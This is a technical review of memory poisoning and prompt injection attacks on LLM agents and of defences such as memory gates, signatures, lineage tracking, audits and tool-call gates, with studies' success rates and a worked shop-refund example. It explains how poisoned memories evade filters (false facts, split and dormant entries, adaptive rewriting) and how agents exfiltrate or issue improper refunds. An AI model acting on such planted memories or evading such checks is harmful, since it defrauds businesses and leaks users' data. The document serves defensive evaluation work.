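An attacker must get an ordinary prompt injection into the context each time it is used, but needs to write a poisoned memory successfully only once. If a malicious ticket leads an agent to save a note that later prompts it to request a refund, the ticket is no longer in the context by then, and the note looks like the agent's own. Provenance labels can still block the refund call, but only if the orchestrator saved the ticket's label with the note.

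### Why a check at entry can miss it

Prompt injection detectors look for text that gives instructions, but a false fact may not contain any. Dash and colleagues tested four of these detectors on memory attacks. The best was PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as its judge. It caught 84% of attacks that contained recognisable commands or similar signals and 43% of those that didn't. Adapting it to memory poisoning didn't help.

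Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, found a wider gap between emails they wrote in two styles. PromptArmor, running on a ChatGPT model, flagged 85% of the emails that gave direct instructions, but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests.

An attacker can also split a false claim across several entries. The first might record that the shop has a second returns desk, the second that this desk handles urgent cases, and the third its address. Each is plausible alone, and the harm appears only when the orchestrator retrieves them together. Other entries have no effect until a particular situation arises, such as the monthly report to the accountant, so a check has no bad call to detect when the agent stores them.

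Sometimes the check examines the wrong text. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, tested two filters that inspected the user's request. Neither received the attack, which was in a document that the agent retrieved afterwards.

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) claims to prove that no fixed filter judging entries only by their content can guarantee protection against an attacker who adapts. It argues that such an attacker can always write fluent, relevant text containing a false claim. As stated, the theorem is too broad, since a filter that rejects every entry is a counterexample. But a filter that admits useful entries can't tell from content alone whether "refunds over $50 need approval" or "refunds over $500 need approval" is true. It needs the policy itself or reliable information about who wrote the entry.

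### How often the attacks work

MINJA, a 2025 attack, needs only an ordinary user's access. The attacker asks questions that lead the agent to store misleading examples in a memory shared among users. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) cite reported success rates of over 95% for planting these examples and over 70% for changing later answers on most datasets. They argue that those tests favoured the attacker because the memory started out nearly empty.

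Sunil and colleagues retested the attack on an agent that answers questions about hospital records. The attacker tried to make it return one patient's data when a clinician asked about another, using 50 variants of the misleading text. The success rates were:

| Memory before the attack | Entries retrieved per question | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six legitimate entries | 3 | 7% | 0% |
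| Six legitimate entries | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Two of the six legitimate entries were about the patient, and they tended to keep the planted ones from being retrieved. Retrieving more entries brought the planted ones back. The shop could therefore expect some protection from a long-standing customer's history, but none for a new customer.

Sunil and colleagues suggest that the millions of records in a real hospital would make an attack very unlikely to succeed. Their test doesn't establish this. It used one pair of patients and one question, and ranked memories by how many characters differed from the question. Success depends on how many legitimate entries rank above the planted one, however large the store is. Sharma cites AgentPoison, an earlier attack that succeeded 62% of the time with one poisoned entry among 23,000, although its attackers could write directly to the store.

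Torres and colleagues also gave their agents legitimate memories first, from a simulated working week, but their attack still succeeded often. They sent misleading emails and calendar invitations to office assistants built on five memory designs and four language models. About 98% of the attacks were stored in memory, and on average they changed the agent's behaviour about 60% of the time. The researchers had tuned the attack text to resemble the requests that would later retrieve it, which made it harder for legitimate memories to crowd it out.

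Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, ran the broadest comparison of defences, with 1,227 cases and ten language models. The planted content arrived through user messages, tool results or other agents. Without a defence, between 55% and 67% of responses matched the attacker's aim, depending on the model. Averaged over the models, the results were:

| Defence | All attacks | One harmful entry | Split entries | Dormant entries | Correct answers without an attack |
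|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Favour reliable sources at retrieval | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sanitise memories | 27.3% | 8.4% | 29.8% | 37.0% | 93.0% |
| Check consistency before storing | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| Combined defence | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

The check before storing almost eliminated single harmful entries but let through more than a fifth of split and dormant ones. The combined defence filtered entries when they were written and reweighted them at retrieval, which reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. By contrast, a standard filter that rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability cut accuracy to 61%, and 59% of attacks still succeeded.

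The design of an agent's memory also makes a large difference to whether planted content affects later sessions. Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, with the same language model. OpenClaw stored the planted content in 34% of cases and acted on 17% of what it had stored. Hermes stored it in 67% of cases and acted on 65% of what it had stored. With each type of attack weighted equally, about 5% of attempts on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes changed a later session. Hermes saves more readily and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model calls a search tool.

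A model that rarely acts on a stored instruction may have lacked the opportunity rather than resisted it. Leong planted an instruction to copy outgoing emails to an attacker. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 leaked nothing in 40 runs each, but the task asked only for a draft, and they almost never sent an email. When Leong supplied the text and asked the models to send it, GPT-5.4 leaked it in all 20 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 5 of 20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6 of 20.

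All these studies ran in test environments, but Dash and colleagues also cite real-world incidents involving Google's Gemini, Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Azure, the last reported by Microsoft's Defender researchers in 2026. These incidents are evidence that the problem exists outside laboratories, but they don't measure how often it affects ordinary users.

### Limits on what the agent may store

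The simplest way to control what an agent stores is to give its memory a fixed set of fields. The shop could let its agent save only a customer's preferred language, chosen from a list, and whether she prefers email or phone. The agent would have no field in which to write "pre-approved for refunds". But it also couldn't remember anything the designers hadn't anticipated, such as a customer's explanation of how her kettle leaks, so she would have to repeat it.

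If the agent may save free text, another model can review each entry first. Torres and colleagues built such a gate, AM-Sentry, with several levels of strictness. At the middle level, a language model scores an entry's type t, from 0 for a fact to 1 for an instruction, and its origin o, from 0 for unknown to 1 for the user. Code then calculates

V = t × (1 − o)

and rejects the entry if V is 0.6 or more. An instruction from an unknown source gets V = 1. But a fact gets V = 0 whatever its source, so the false note about customer 88 would pass this test. The entry also needs a sufficient usefulness score, which it can reach with no trust at all if the model judges it essential. At this level, agents running on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash still stored at least 70% of the planted messages.

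At the strictest level, a model scores each entry against a seven-point checklist, which includes whether the entry could change the agent's behaviour or contradicts other memories. A second model reviews the scores and the source information for signs that the entry manipulated the first model. The second model doesn't receive the entry itself, which makes it harder to manipulate the same way. This level cut the share of attacks stored to an average of 15% across three models, but agents using Llama 3.1 8B, which handled the checklist badly, still stored 77%.

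The agent's answers became only slightly less useful. In tests of one memory design, their similarity to the reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.01 to 0.04 for most models. However, Torres and colleagues chose the weights by intuition and didn't test against attackers who knew about the checklist.

Sunil and colleagues' memory gate failed badly with two different models. It gave each candidate entry a trust score from 0 to 1, using several checks that included a model's judgement. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 candidates, leaving the agent with no memory to use. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, and 54 of those were malicious. Every accepted entry scored 1.0, so raising the threshold couldn't have removed the malicious ones.

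A gate must also run at a point in the agent's loop where it can block a write to memory, such as the memory hook in OWASP's draft standard.

### Signatures and lineage

Software can keep provenance with an entry by signing it when the agent writes it. Sharma's system, SMSR, computes a short code from the entry's text, its session, the time and a secret key. Before using the entry, the orchestrator recomputes the code and discards the entry if the two codes don't match. In tests where attackers wrote directly to the database without the key, this cut the attack success rate from 93–100% to zero. The agent answered 90% of ordinary questions correctly both with and without signatures. However, changing the key invalidates every memory signed with the old one.

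The signature shows that the entry came through the approved path and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the entry is true. The note about customer 88, for example, would have a valid signature. When attackers used the agent normally, the system signed their false entries, and the attacks succeeded as often as before.

MemLineage therefore also records which earlier entries contributed to each new one. A ticket may lead to a summary, the summary to a note, and the note to a procedure. Each link has a weight w from 0 to 1 that estimates how much the older entry influenced the newer one. Let r be an entry's risk, from 0 for trusted to 3 for external. A new entry c gets the highest risk among the entries p that influenced it strongly enough:

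r(c) = max { r(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

The operator sets the threshold τ. If every link from the ticket to the procedure is above τ, the procedure keeps the ticket's risk level, and MemLineage can block a payment that depends on the procedure. Rewording the text at each step doesn't remove the label.

The threshold matters more as the chain gets longer. Ouyang and Hou model a case in which the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link has 70% of the weight before it. The fifth link's weight is then 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22, so a threshold of 0.3 would break the chain. MemLineage would then trust the final entry, because by default it fails open and trusts any entry with no strong links. The operator can reverse that default, but harmless entries would then look suspicious more often.

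A second language model can assign the weights, but this adds a call for each write, and the model can make mistakes. Giving every retrieved entry a weight of 1 avoids the extra call and doesn't miss a recorded link, but it extends label creep to everything the agent stores.

Ouyang and Hou tested MemLineage mainly with a scripted agent. Signatures alone stopped one of three kinds of attack, and adding lineage stopped all three. They also ran six banking tests on a real model that they had deliberately made vulnerable. Attacks succeeded in all six without lineage and in none with it. They report no loss of usefulness in the scripted tests, but those tests can't measure how often a busy agent would lose access to memories it needs.

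### Separate memories and expiry dates

MINJA spreads because one user's entries reach another user's session. The shop can prevent this by storing each customer's memories under that customer's account number and having code, rather than the model, choose which store to search. A false note from customer 88's ticket then can't affect other customers, but it can still affect her own refunds, which she would have a motive to influence.

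Separation also prevents useful sharing. If one customer's case reveals that a batch of kettles has faulty lids, the next customer's session won't have that information. Sunil and colleagues' hospital agent shares its memory because one clinician's question can help with another's. The shop could have employees add such lessons to a common document that the agent can read but not edit, though this would take some staff time.

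The system can also separate memories by task. The agent may need a note about parcel tracking when it talks to a courier, but not when it issues a refund. Separation gives a dormant entry fewer chances to be retrieved in the situation it was written for, but the agent will sometimes miss a helpful connection between the two tasks.

An expiry date limits how long a bad entry can do harm. Sunil and colleagues instead reduce an entry's trust score as it ages and stop retrieving it below a threshold. If the score halves every 30 days, an entry that starts at 1.0 falls below 0.5 after a month. This doesn't stop an attacker who acts within that month, and it lowers the scores of the customer's true preferences at the same rate. In a simulation of retrieval with a threshold of 0.5, the filter would have excluded none of the 54 malicious entries that had received perfect scores.

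A memory entry shouldn't be renewed automatically just because an agent used it successfully. Hermes can revise its stored procedures after each run, and Dash and colleagues warn that it treats steps that ran without an error as confirmed. A planted step that copies an email to an outsider causes no error, so it would become more established with each run. An employee's confirmation is a better reason to renew an entry.

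### Checks at retrieval

A check at retrieval can use the current request and the other memories about to enter the context, which weren't available when the agent stored the entry, so it can catch split entries as they come together. Gao and colleagues found that when split entries got past defences that filtered before storage and reached the context together, they caused the bad response 84% of the time.

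AM-Sentry uses a language model to screen retrieved memories and remove those that are irrelevant, contain instructions from untrusted sources, contradict trusted information or make unverifiable claims from outside. Together with the strictest storage rules, this screen reduced the average attack success rate to below 12% with three models and to 20% with Llama. The screen may discard a true memory because it contradicts an older one, for example after a customer moves house.

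Leong's most drastic defence, removing the tool for reading stored facts, completely stopped the attack on eight of nine open-weight models. Adding security rules to the prompt left an attack success rate of 78%. But an agent that can't read its stored facts gets little use from its memory. At the shop, removing the tool only from sessions that issue refunds would let the agent keep using its memory in other sessions.

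### What SMSR's certificate assumes

SMSR also tries to limit false entries that carry valid signatures, and this part has a mathematical guarantee. The orchestrator retrieves m candidate entries, draws k of them at random and has the model answer from those. It repeats this n times with fresh draws. A judge model labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer with the most common label.

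If t of the m candidates are poisoned, the probability that one draw contains none of them is

p = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In the worst case, every draw with a poisoned entry produces a malicious answer. The probability that at least half of the n answers are malicious is then

δ = Σ C(n, i) (1 − p)ⁱ pⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = ⌈n/2⌉ to n.

With one poisoned entry among 20 candidates and five entries per draw, p is 0.75. At least three of five draws must then contain the poisoned entry, which happens with probability

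10(0.25)³(0.75)² + 5(0.25)⁴(0.75) + (0.25)⁵ ≈ 10.4%.

Sharma measured 8.0% in 450 trials. With ten legitimate entries and one poisoned, the bound is 41.5% and the measured rate was 37.8%. With three poisoned entries among the 20, the bound is 68.4%, so an attacker can weaken the guarantee by getting more entries into the candidate set, unless the shop limits how many each customer can add.

The certificate also assumes that the signing key stays secret and that the judge labels answers correctly. Each test scenario specified the correct and malicious answers in advance, which a real ticket wouldn't do. The proof also has a smaller gap. It assumes that a malicious result needs three of the five votes, but with three possible labels, two malicious answers could tie with two correct ones if the fifth is neither.

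In ordinary use, the share of questions answered correctly fell from 90% to 85%, because a random draw sometimes leaves out the entry the model needs. Each question also requires the model to answer five times and the judge to run. Sharma compared SMSR with a version of A-MemGuard that answers once with memory and once without, and uses the answer without memory if the two disagree. Attacks on that version succeeded 3.8% of the time, so it did at least as well as SMSR in that test, although it has no certificate.

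The 10.4% applies to one answer, and the overall risk rises if an attacker can ask repeatedly, because each question uses new draws. That risk may be acceptable for a question about opening hours, but a payment still needs an approval record and a price limit.

### Finding and removing a bad memory

Suppose an employee notices that the agent has refunded several customers without asking for photos. One or more entries in its memory are probably responsible. *MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) searches for such entries by replaying the harmful event, removing one retrieved memory at a time and measuring how much less harmful the agent's output becomes. The shop would have to run these replays with simulated tools, or the audit would issue the refunds again.

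Removing one entry at a time can miss duplicates. If two notes both say that customer 88 is pre-approved, deleting either one changes nothing, and both look innocent. MemAudit therefore also scores how strongly each entry contradicts others on the same subject, and ranks the suspects by a weighted combination:

suspicion = 0.6 × effect on the harmful output + 0.4 × inconsistency with other memories

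Both parts are first scaled to a common range. Tan and colleagues tested this against MINJA, with 15% to 20% of the memory poisoned. On GPT-4o, deleting the top-ranked entries cut the attack success rate from 70% to 0% on a question-answering task and from 83% to 0% on a planning task. With a DeepSeek model, the attack success rate on question answering fell from 70% to 10%. Deleting the same number of entries at random barely helped.

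An audit like this can start only after someone has noticed the harm. It can also delete true entries that contradict neighbouring entries. The main results measure success on the attacked tasks, so they reveal little about how much useful memory was lost elsewhere.

For this reason, the shop should quarantine suspect entries before deleting them. The orchestrator moves them to a store that the agent can't search, and an employee can restore any that turn out to be true. The shop can also quarantine new entries from untrusted sources until someone reviews them. But then the agent can't use what a customer said yesterday if nobody has reviewed it yet, and the extra reviews add to approval fatigue.

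Rollback restores memory to an earlier state. If the bad note dates from 3 September, the shop can load the copy from 2 September, but it loses everything the agent learned afterwards. Lineage records link each entry to the entries it came from, so software can remove only the note and everything derived from it. This works only if the orchestrator recorded the links when the agent wrote the entries, and a missed link leaves a poisoned summary in memory.

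MemLineage records each deletion with a tombstone, a signed marker that names the deleted entry and gives the reason. Its log keeps a hash of the original, so nobody can secretly rewrite history. The shop could still erase the text itself, which a customer may have a legal right to demand.

Deleting the memory isn't enough if the agent can still read its source. In Leong's tests, three models that could no longer read the stored instruction found it again in the original document and followed it in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs. The shop therefore also has to remove the hostile document or ticket from the agent's searches, or the agent may read it and save the same note again.

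Cleaning the memory doesn't recover refunds already sent. If the orchestrator logs which memories were in the context for each call, an employee can list every refund the bad note may have influenced and check those orders. Without that log, she would have to review every refund since 3 September.

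## How to tell whether a guardrail works

Suppose that after removing the bad note, the shop adds a rule that the agent must have a photo on file before it refunds a broken item. A month passes without a suspicious refund. The rule may be working, or nobody may have tried to cheat, or the cheats may have started sending photos. To find out, the shop has to run the agent with and without the rule on cases where the shop already knows the right outcome.

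### What to measure

No single number is enough, because a useless guardrail can do well on any one of them:

| Measure | Definition | How a useless guardrail can score well |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's aim | It blocks every call |
| False-block rate | Share of legitimate calls that the guardrail refuses | It blocks nothing |
| Tasks completed without attack | Share of ordinary tasks that the agent finishes correctly | It blocks nothing |
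| Tasks completed under attack | The same share when hostile text is present | The attacks are too weak to distract the agent |
| Consistency | Share of tasks that the agent completes in every one of several runs | The tasks are easy |
| Latency | Time that the check adds | It checks almost nothing |

*NOMOS*, which compiles a written policy into fixed rules, shows that a guardrail can stop more attacks while the agent completes far fewer ordinary tasks. On a set of simulated Slack tasks, one repair to the rules cut the number of attacks that ran from 15 in 105 to none, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%.

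Its developers also compared the rules with Progent, which drafts new permissions for each task, on 16 simulated banking tasks with the same agent model:

| Defence | Attack success | Completed without attack | Completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% | 52.1% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% | 67.4% |

With only 16 tasks, the gap between 62.5% and 70.8% could be chance. The benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the attacker gets the money, so the 0.0% leaves out attacks that would have lost the account holder money in other ways. In 8 of 288 attacks, the agent made the payment the attacker had asked for but sent it to someone the account holder had paid before.

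Consistency matters because the agent handles each real ticket once. If a task succeeded in c of n test runs, the estimated probability that k runs would all succeed is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C counts combinations, as in SMSR's formula. The average over all tasks is called pass^k. A task that succeeded in three of five runs gets 60% for k = 1 and 3/10, or 30%, for k = 2. Two agents can have the same average success and very different consistency. If one always completes half its tasks and never the rest, its pass^5 is 50%. If the other has an even chance on every task, its pass^5 is about 3%.

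For latency, the slowest calls matter as much as the typical one. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) timed its tool-call firewall over 1,000 calls on a local machine. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 1% of calls were delayed by more than 23.1 milliseconds. The shop should also time whole tickets, because a refusal makes the agent try again and a reviewing model adds its own calls. The NOMOS developers rebuilt PolicyGuard, which has a model read the conversation before each change, and the average airline simulation took 74% longer with it.

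### Checking the database instead of the agent's report

An agent that refunds $400 for a $40 kettle may tell the customer that the refund is correct, because a policy-permissive tool returns no error when a call breaks policy.

τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Barres and Dong (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, introduced, therefore doesn't rely on that message to establish what the agent did. For airline and retail tasks, as *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains, software compares the final database with the state it should be in, and a separate score covers what the agent communicated to the customer. Reddy and colleagues found that in 78% of an agent's failures on the airline tasks, the database was wrong although no tool had returned an error.

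A comparison like this is reliable only if the expected state, which people write, is correct. Mistakes in an earlier release of the airline tasks limited how high agents could score, and the benchmark's maintainers have since corrected them. The state also has to include everything the agent can change. For example, an email that sends the neighbour's address to a stranger doesn't change the order database, so the test also needs a simulated mailbox.

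An agent can also break a rule and still reach the correct final state. If the airline requires the customer's confirmation before any change, an agent that skips the question and guesses right produces the same database as one that asked. The NOMOS developers counted such violations separately. Without a gate, 66.3% of their airline agent's changes broke at least one of the rules they checked, or 36.8% on a looser reading of the confirmation rule. A company therefore has to decide what its own policy means before it can measure violations.

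### The airline gate experiment

Reddy and colleagues ran the most informative test of simple gates so far. They used the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, as the agent and GPT-4.1 as the customer. The airline's tools are policy-permissive, so they don't enforce its rules. Four gates, the read-only checks described earlier, rejected:

- cancellations that the rules on fares, timing, insurance or flights already taken don't allow;
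- baggage changes with the wrong price, or that remove bags against the policy;
- any change to the number of passengers;
- any change to a record that the agent hadn't read in that session.

Both conditions ran the same code apart from the gates. The benchmark works out the final state by replaying the agent's calls in a fresh copy of the database that has no gates. Reddy and colleagues therefore had to delete the blocked calls from the record first, or the replay could have made the changes the gates had prevented.

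| Runs per task | Success without gates | Success with gates | Gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74 of 250 (29.6%) | 105 of 250 (42.0%) | 12.4 points | 4.0 to 21.2 |
| 15, with new random seeds | 231 of 750 (30.8%) | 323 of 750 (43.1%) | 12.3 points | 4.1 to 21.3 |

The repeat makes it unlikely that luck in individual runs explains the gain. But tripling the number of runs barely narrowed the interval, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 50 tasks. Learning whether the gain carries over to other requests would require testing the same gates on new tasks.

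The gates also made the agent more consistent. They raised the estimated share of tasks it would complete five times in a row from 8.0% to 26.0%.

### Where the 12.4 points came from

A gate can change a run only if it fires, meaning that it rejects a call. If the gates caused the improvement, most of it should come from tasks where one fired:

overall gain ≈ share of tasks where a gate fires × gain on those tasks

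At least one gate fired on 26 of the 50 tasks, and success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, or 19.2 points before rounding. That accounts for 26/50 × 19.2, or about 10 points, of the 12.4-point overall gain. On the other 24 tasks, success rose by 5.0 points, which contributes 24/50 × 5.0, or 2.4 points. Those 2.4 points are probably noise, because no gate fired on those tasks and the interval for their gain runs from −5.0 to +14.2.

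Reddy and colleagues also checked whether each block was right, by comparing it with a reference solution to the task. They pooled several runs and included a fifth gate, for changes to basic-economy tickets, that wasn't part of the main test:

| Gate | Times it fired | Correct blocks | Change in success when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 (100%) | −2 points |
| Read before writing | 90 | 70 (78%) | +3 points |
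| Baggage | 42 | 2 (5%) | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 (83%) | +6 points |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 (100%) | +4 points |

Removing any gate except the cancellation gate raised the agent's success rate. Most of these increases are too small to trust individually because the interval for the whole experiment was so wide. The evidence against the baggage gate is stronger, since nearly all its blocks were wrong. This problem was not visible in the overall gain of 12.4 points, so a company that tests only its complete set of rules can keep a harmful one for years.

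In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. With the gates, which check the booking in the database, the agent handled this correctly in 16 of 16 runs across several configurations. Without them, it did so at most once in 16. But a correct block doesn't always lead the agent to complete the task. In another case, the agent repeatedly attempted calls that the gate blocked, and it failed all five runs.

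Two control tests support this explanation. In τ²-bench's retail domain, many tools already check the rules themselves, so gates have little to add. With gates, success on eight retail tasks fell from 40 of 64 runs to 37. The difference could be chance, although a bug in one gate also blocked some corrected calls. Self-checking tools may also be why PolicyGuide hardly improved the retail score. On BFCL, a function-calling benchmark where bad calls generally return errors, a gate never fired in 200 cases. Success was 52.5% without it and 51.0% with it, which gives an idea of how much scores vary when a guardrail does nothing.

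With GPT-5.2 as the agent, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. This result is only suggestive, because Reddy and colleagues ran each task five times but did not repeat the experiment, and the interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. A gate fired in 43 of the 250 runs, so this stronger model still attempted forbidden changes. On three tasks where gates fired, it did worse with gates than without them.

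The experiment doesn't show why the agent recovered. Each gate returned a reason for the refusal, and the agent may have benefited from the explanation as much as from the block. JevAct's developers had a similar problem when flagging every call helped one model as much as real checks did. Adding a condition where the gate blocks the same calls but returns only "rejected" would separate the two effects. Reddy and colleagues also based their gates on the same policy that the tasks test, and didn't try stating the four rules more forcefully in the prompt.

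### Perfect scores on small tests

AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in its developers' test. It searches the arguments of each call for 22 patterns in seven categories, such as database commands hidden in text and requests for password files. The developers built the attacks from published techniques of the same kinds, so the test shows that the patterns catch the kinds of attack they were written for. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS may miss new variants.

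Ravindran and Deochake (2026) report in *ToolGuardian* that their system decided correctly whether to allow a tool call in all 20 test scenarios, eight of which involved combinations of calls. They designed the scenarios together with the rules, and say the result shows that the program matches its specification, not how well it would work in practice. The test couldn't rank the three versions of the system, which were based on logical rules, ordinary code and a language model, because all three scored 20 out of 20.

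Even if the developers had drawn these cases at random, the samples would be small. If a guardrail fails on a share q of all cases, the probability of no failures in n random cases is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this probability falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is about 6% for 48 cases and about 14% for 20 cases. A tester needs 299 random cases without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1%.

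AEGIS also wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. If the calls are treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.4% to 2.6%. But all six were legitimate database queries containing "or", which resembles a common attack. The rate elsewhere therefore depends on how often an agent writes such queries, such as a shop's search for "kettles or toasters", and could be far above 2.6% or even zero.

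The choice of tasks can also inflate a gain. Reddy and colleagues measured an improvement of 30.0 points on eight airline tasks chosen because they had many of the mistakes that the gates catch. The improvement on all 50 tasks, which they report as their main result, was 12.4 points.

The choice of scoring categories can also make a guardrail look better than it is. ToolGuardian also vets tools before the agent may use them. In one test, it admitted all eight harmless tools only with restrictions, and the scoring counted these as correct approvals. If the restrictions stop a tool from working properly, the result is closer to a false block for its developer.

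Ravindran and Deochake recommend mutation tests, in which the tester breaks a rule on purpose and checks whether any test fails. For example, the shop could change its 90-day refund limit to 900 days. If every test still passes, none of them covers the limit. ToolGuardian's own scenarios did reasonably well in a similar test, in which the researchers removed parts of the system. When they removed the rules on combinations of calls, the version in ordinary code wrongly allowed four scenarios. Ravindran and Deochake also recommend having other people write scenarios.

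### AgentDojo and its fixed attacks

Most of the attack success rates reported so far come from AgentDojo. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes simulated environments that each have tools and a state, such as the contents of a mailbox, with marked places where a tester can insert hostile text. It defines user tasks, which are normal requests, separately from injection tasks, which are attackers' goals. Each task has code that checks the state to decide whether the user or the attacker succeeded, so no model has to judge the outcome.

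The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment. For example, banking has 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks, giving 144 cases. The original release had 97 user tasks and 629 cases, according to *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025). Running the user tasks without injections measures how much ordinary work a defence prevents.

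Researchers still rely on AgentDojo, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it to compare 13 models from six providers. But its standard attacks are fixed texts that have been public for two years. A survey, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), argues that fixed attacks give a false sense of security because they don't respond to what the agent does. It also criticises AgentDojo and similar benchmarks for scoring each case only as a yes or no.

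The standard attacks no longer work on many newer models. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that AgentDojo's built-in attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so any guardrail tested with that model would appear to stop nearly everything. An attack success rate near zero means little unless the same attack often succeeds without the guardrail, as it did in the NOMOS test, where the undefended rate was 46.5%.

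AgentDojo remains useful for measuring how many tasks an agent completes and for checking that a new version of a guardrail still stops old attacks. It can't show how well the guardrail would work against someone trying to get past it.

### Attackers who adapt

A static attack is text written before the test. An adaptive attacker sees the result of each attempt and uses it to change the next one, as a real fraudster with unlimited free tickets could.

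Attacks adapted to a defence can succeed far more often than standard ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Using automated search, trained attack models and a competition with more than 500 people, they got past most of the 12 over 90% of the time. AgentDojo's standard attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of the defences, which rearrange or mark the text in the prompt, while the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

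Those attackers had ample computing power and chose whichever method seemed likeliest to work against each defence, so 90% isn't a forecast for an ordinary shop. Ma and colleagues tested a cheaper attacker, which could rewrite its text only six times for each target and learned only how often it had succeeded. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, attack success was:

| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
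|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, a filter | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI, a filter | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter, a filter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT, which limits the agent's actions with a model's help | 2.6% | 6.4% |

A company relying on the fixed-attack results would have chosen PIGuard, but with it every model also completed at least a quarter fewer ordinary tasks. The adaptive attack weakened every defence with a low fixed-attack score except Progent. CaMeL, which plans before reading untrusted text, gave the best protection overall but reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of the five models.

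The attack's success also depended on the type of request. Ma and colleagues separated requests that state exactly what to do from those that leave the action to whatever the agent reads, such as a to-do list on a web page. Against PIGuard, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of the precise requests and 54.2% of the open ones. "Handle the next ticket" is an open request, so the shop should test requests like that and report them separately, because an average that includes many precise requests would make its agent look safer than it is.

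An attacker's success rate also depends on the number of attempts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The rate rises more slowly than it would if attempts were independent, but quoting only the 4.7% would still be misleading.

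The attacker's skill matters too. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 16 cooperating agents attack several models in 100 scenarios, with the models' external defences switched off. When weaker Gemini models ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in every scenario. When Gemini 4 Argon was also the attacker, it resisted 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios and all 320 in 66%. Three open-weight models resisted in only 1%.

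The attackers in that study tried to make the agent take harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, so that the test could measure whether it followed stray instructions separately from whether it recognised danger. A model might follow a harmless instruction but refuse to make a fraudulent payment, so these figures don't measure how often fraud would succeed. They do show that a guardrail's score can go out of date as attackers change, even if the guardrail and the agent stay the same.

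Enforced rules have had much less of this testing. Narisetty and colleagues point out that most of the evidence for systems such as CaMeL, FIDES and Progent comes from fixed attacks, which had also made the earlier defences look strong. They tested Progent with a small open-weight model. It reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a hand-written adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They say this is consistent with enforced rules being harder to get around, but doesn't prove it. The adaptive attack probably wasn't very strong, since it did worse than the standard ones.

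An attacker who adapts to the price limit will look for harmful calls that it permits, such as a $40 refund for a working kettle. To test this, the shop could give a tester its rules, a set of simulated orders and a week, then count the simulated money lost. The total would also include losses that no predefined attack goal covers.

### Replaying recorded calls before a rule changes

A company that already runs an agent can test guardrails on its own recorded sessions, which are better test material than any benchmark. The hooks where guardrails run can also save a trace, which is a record of a session's messages, tool calls, results and decisions. Before changing a rule, the company can replay these traces by running the new rule on the recorded calls without executing them.

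NOMOS found an error in a telecom rule by replaying recorded runs in which an unguarded agent had completed its task. The policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiled rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in those runs. The same condition also guarded the tool that reactivates a phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. The developers could therefore see that the condition needed repair only where it applied to payment requests.

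They flag a rule if it would refuse at least 90% of a tool's calls in successful runs. That catches rules that defeat their own purpose but is too lenient for everyday use. On the airline and retail tasks, the worst unflagged rule refused five of the six calls (83.3%) to one tool. A shop should look at every refusal of a call that an employee would have wanted, however low the percentage.

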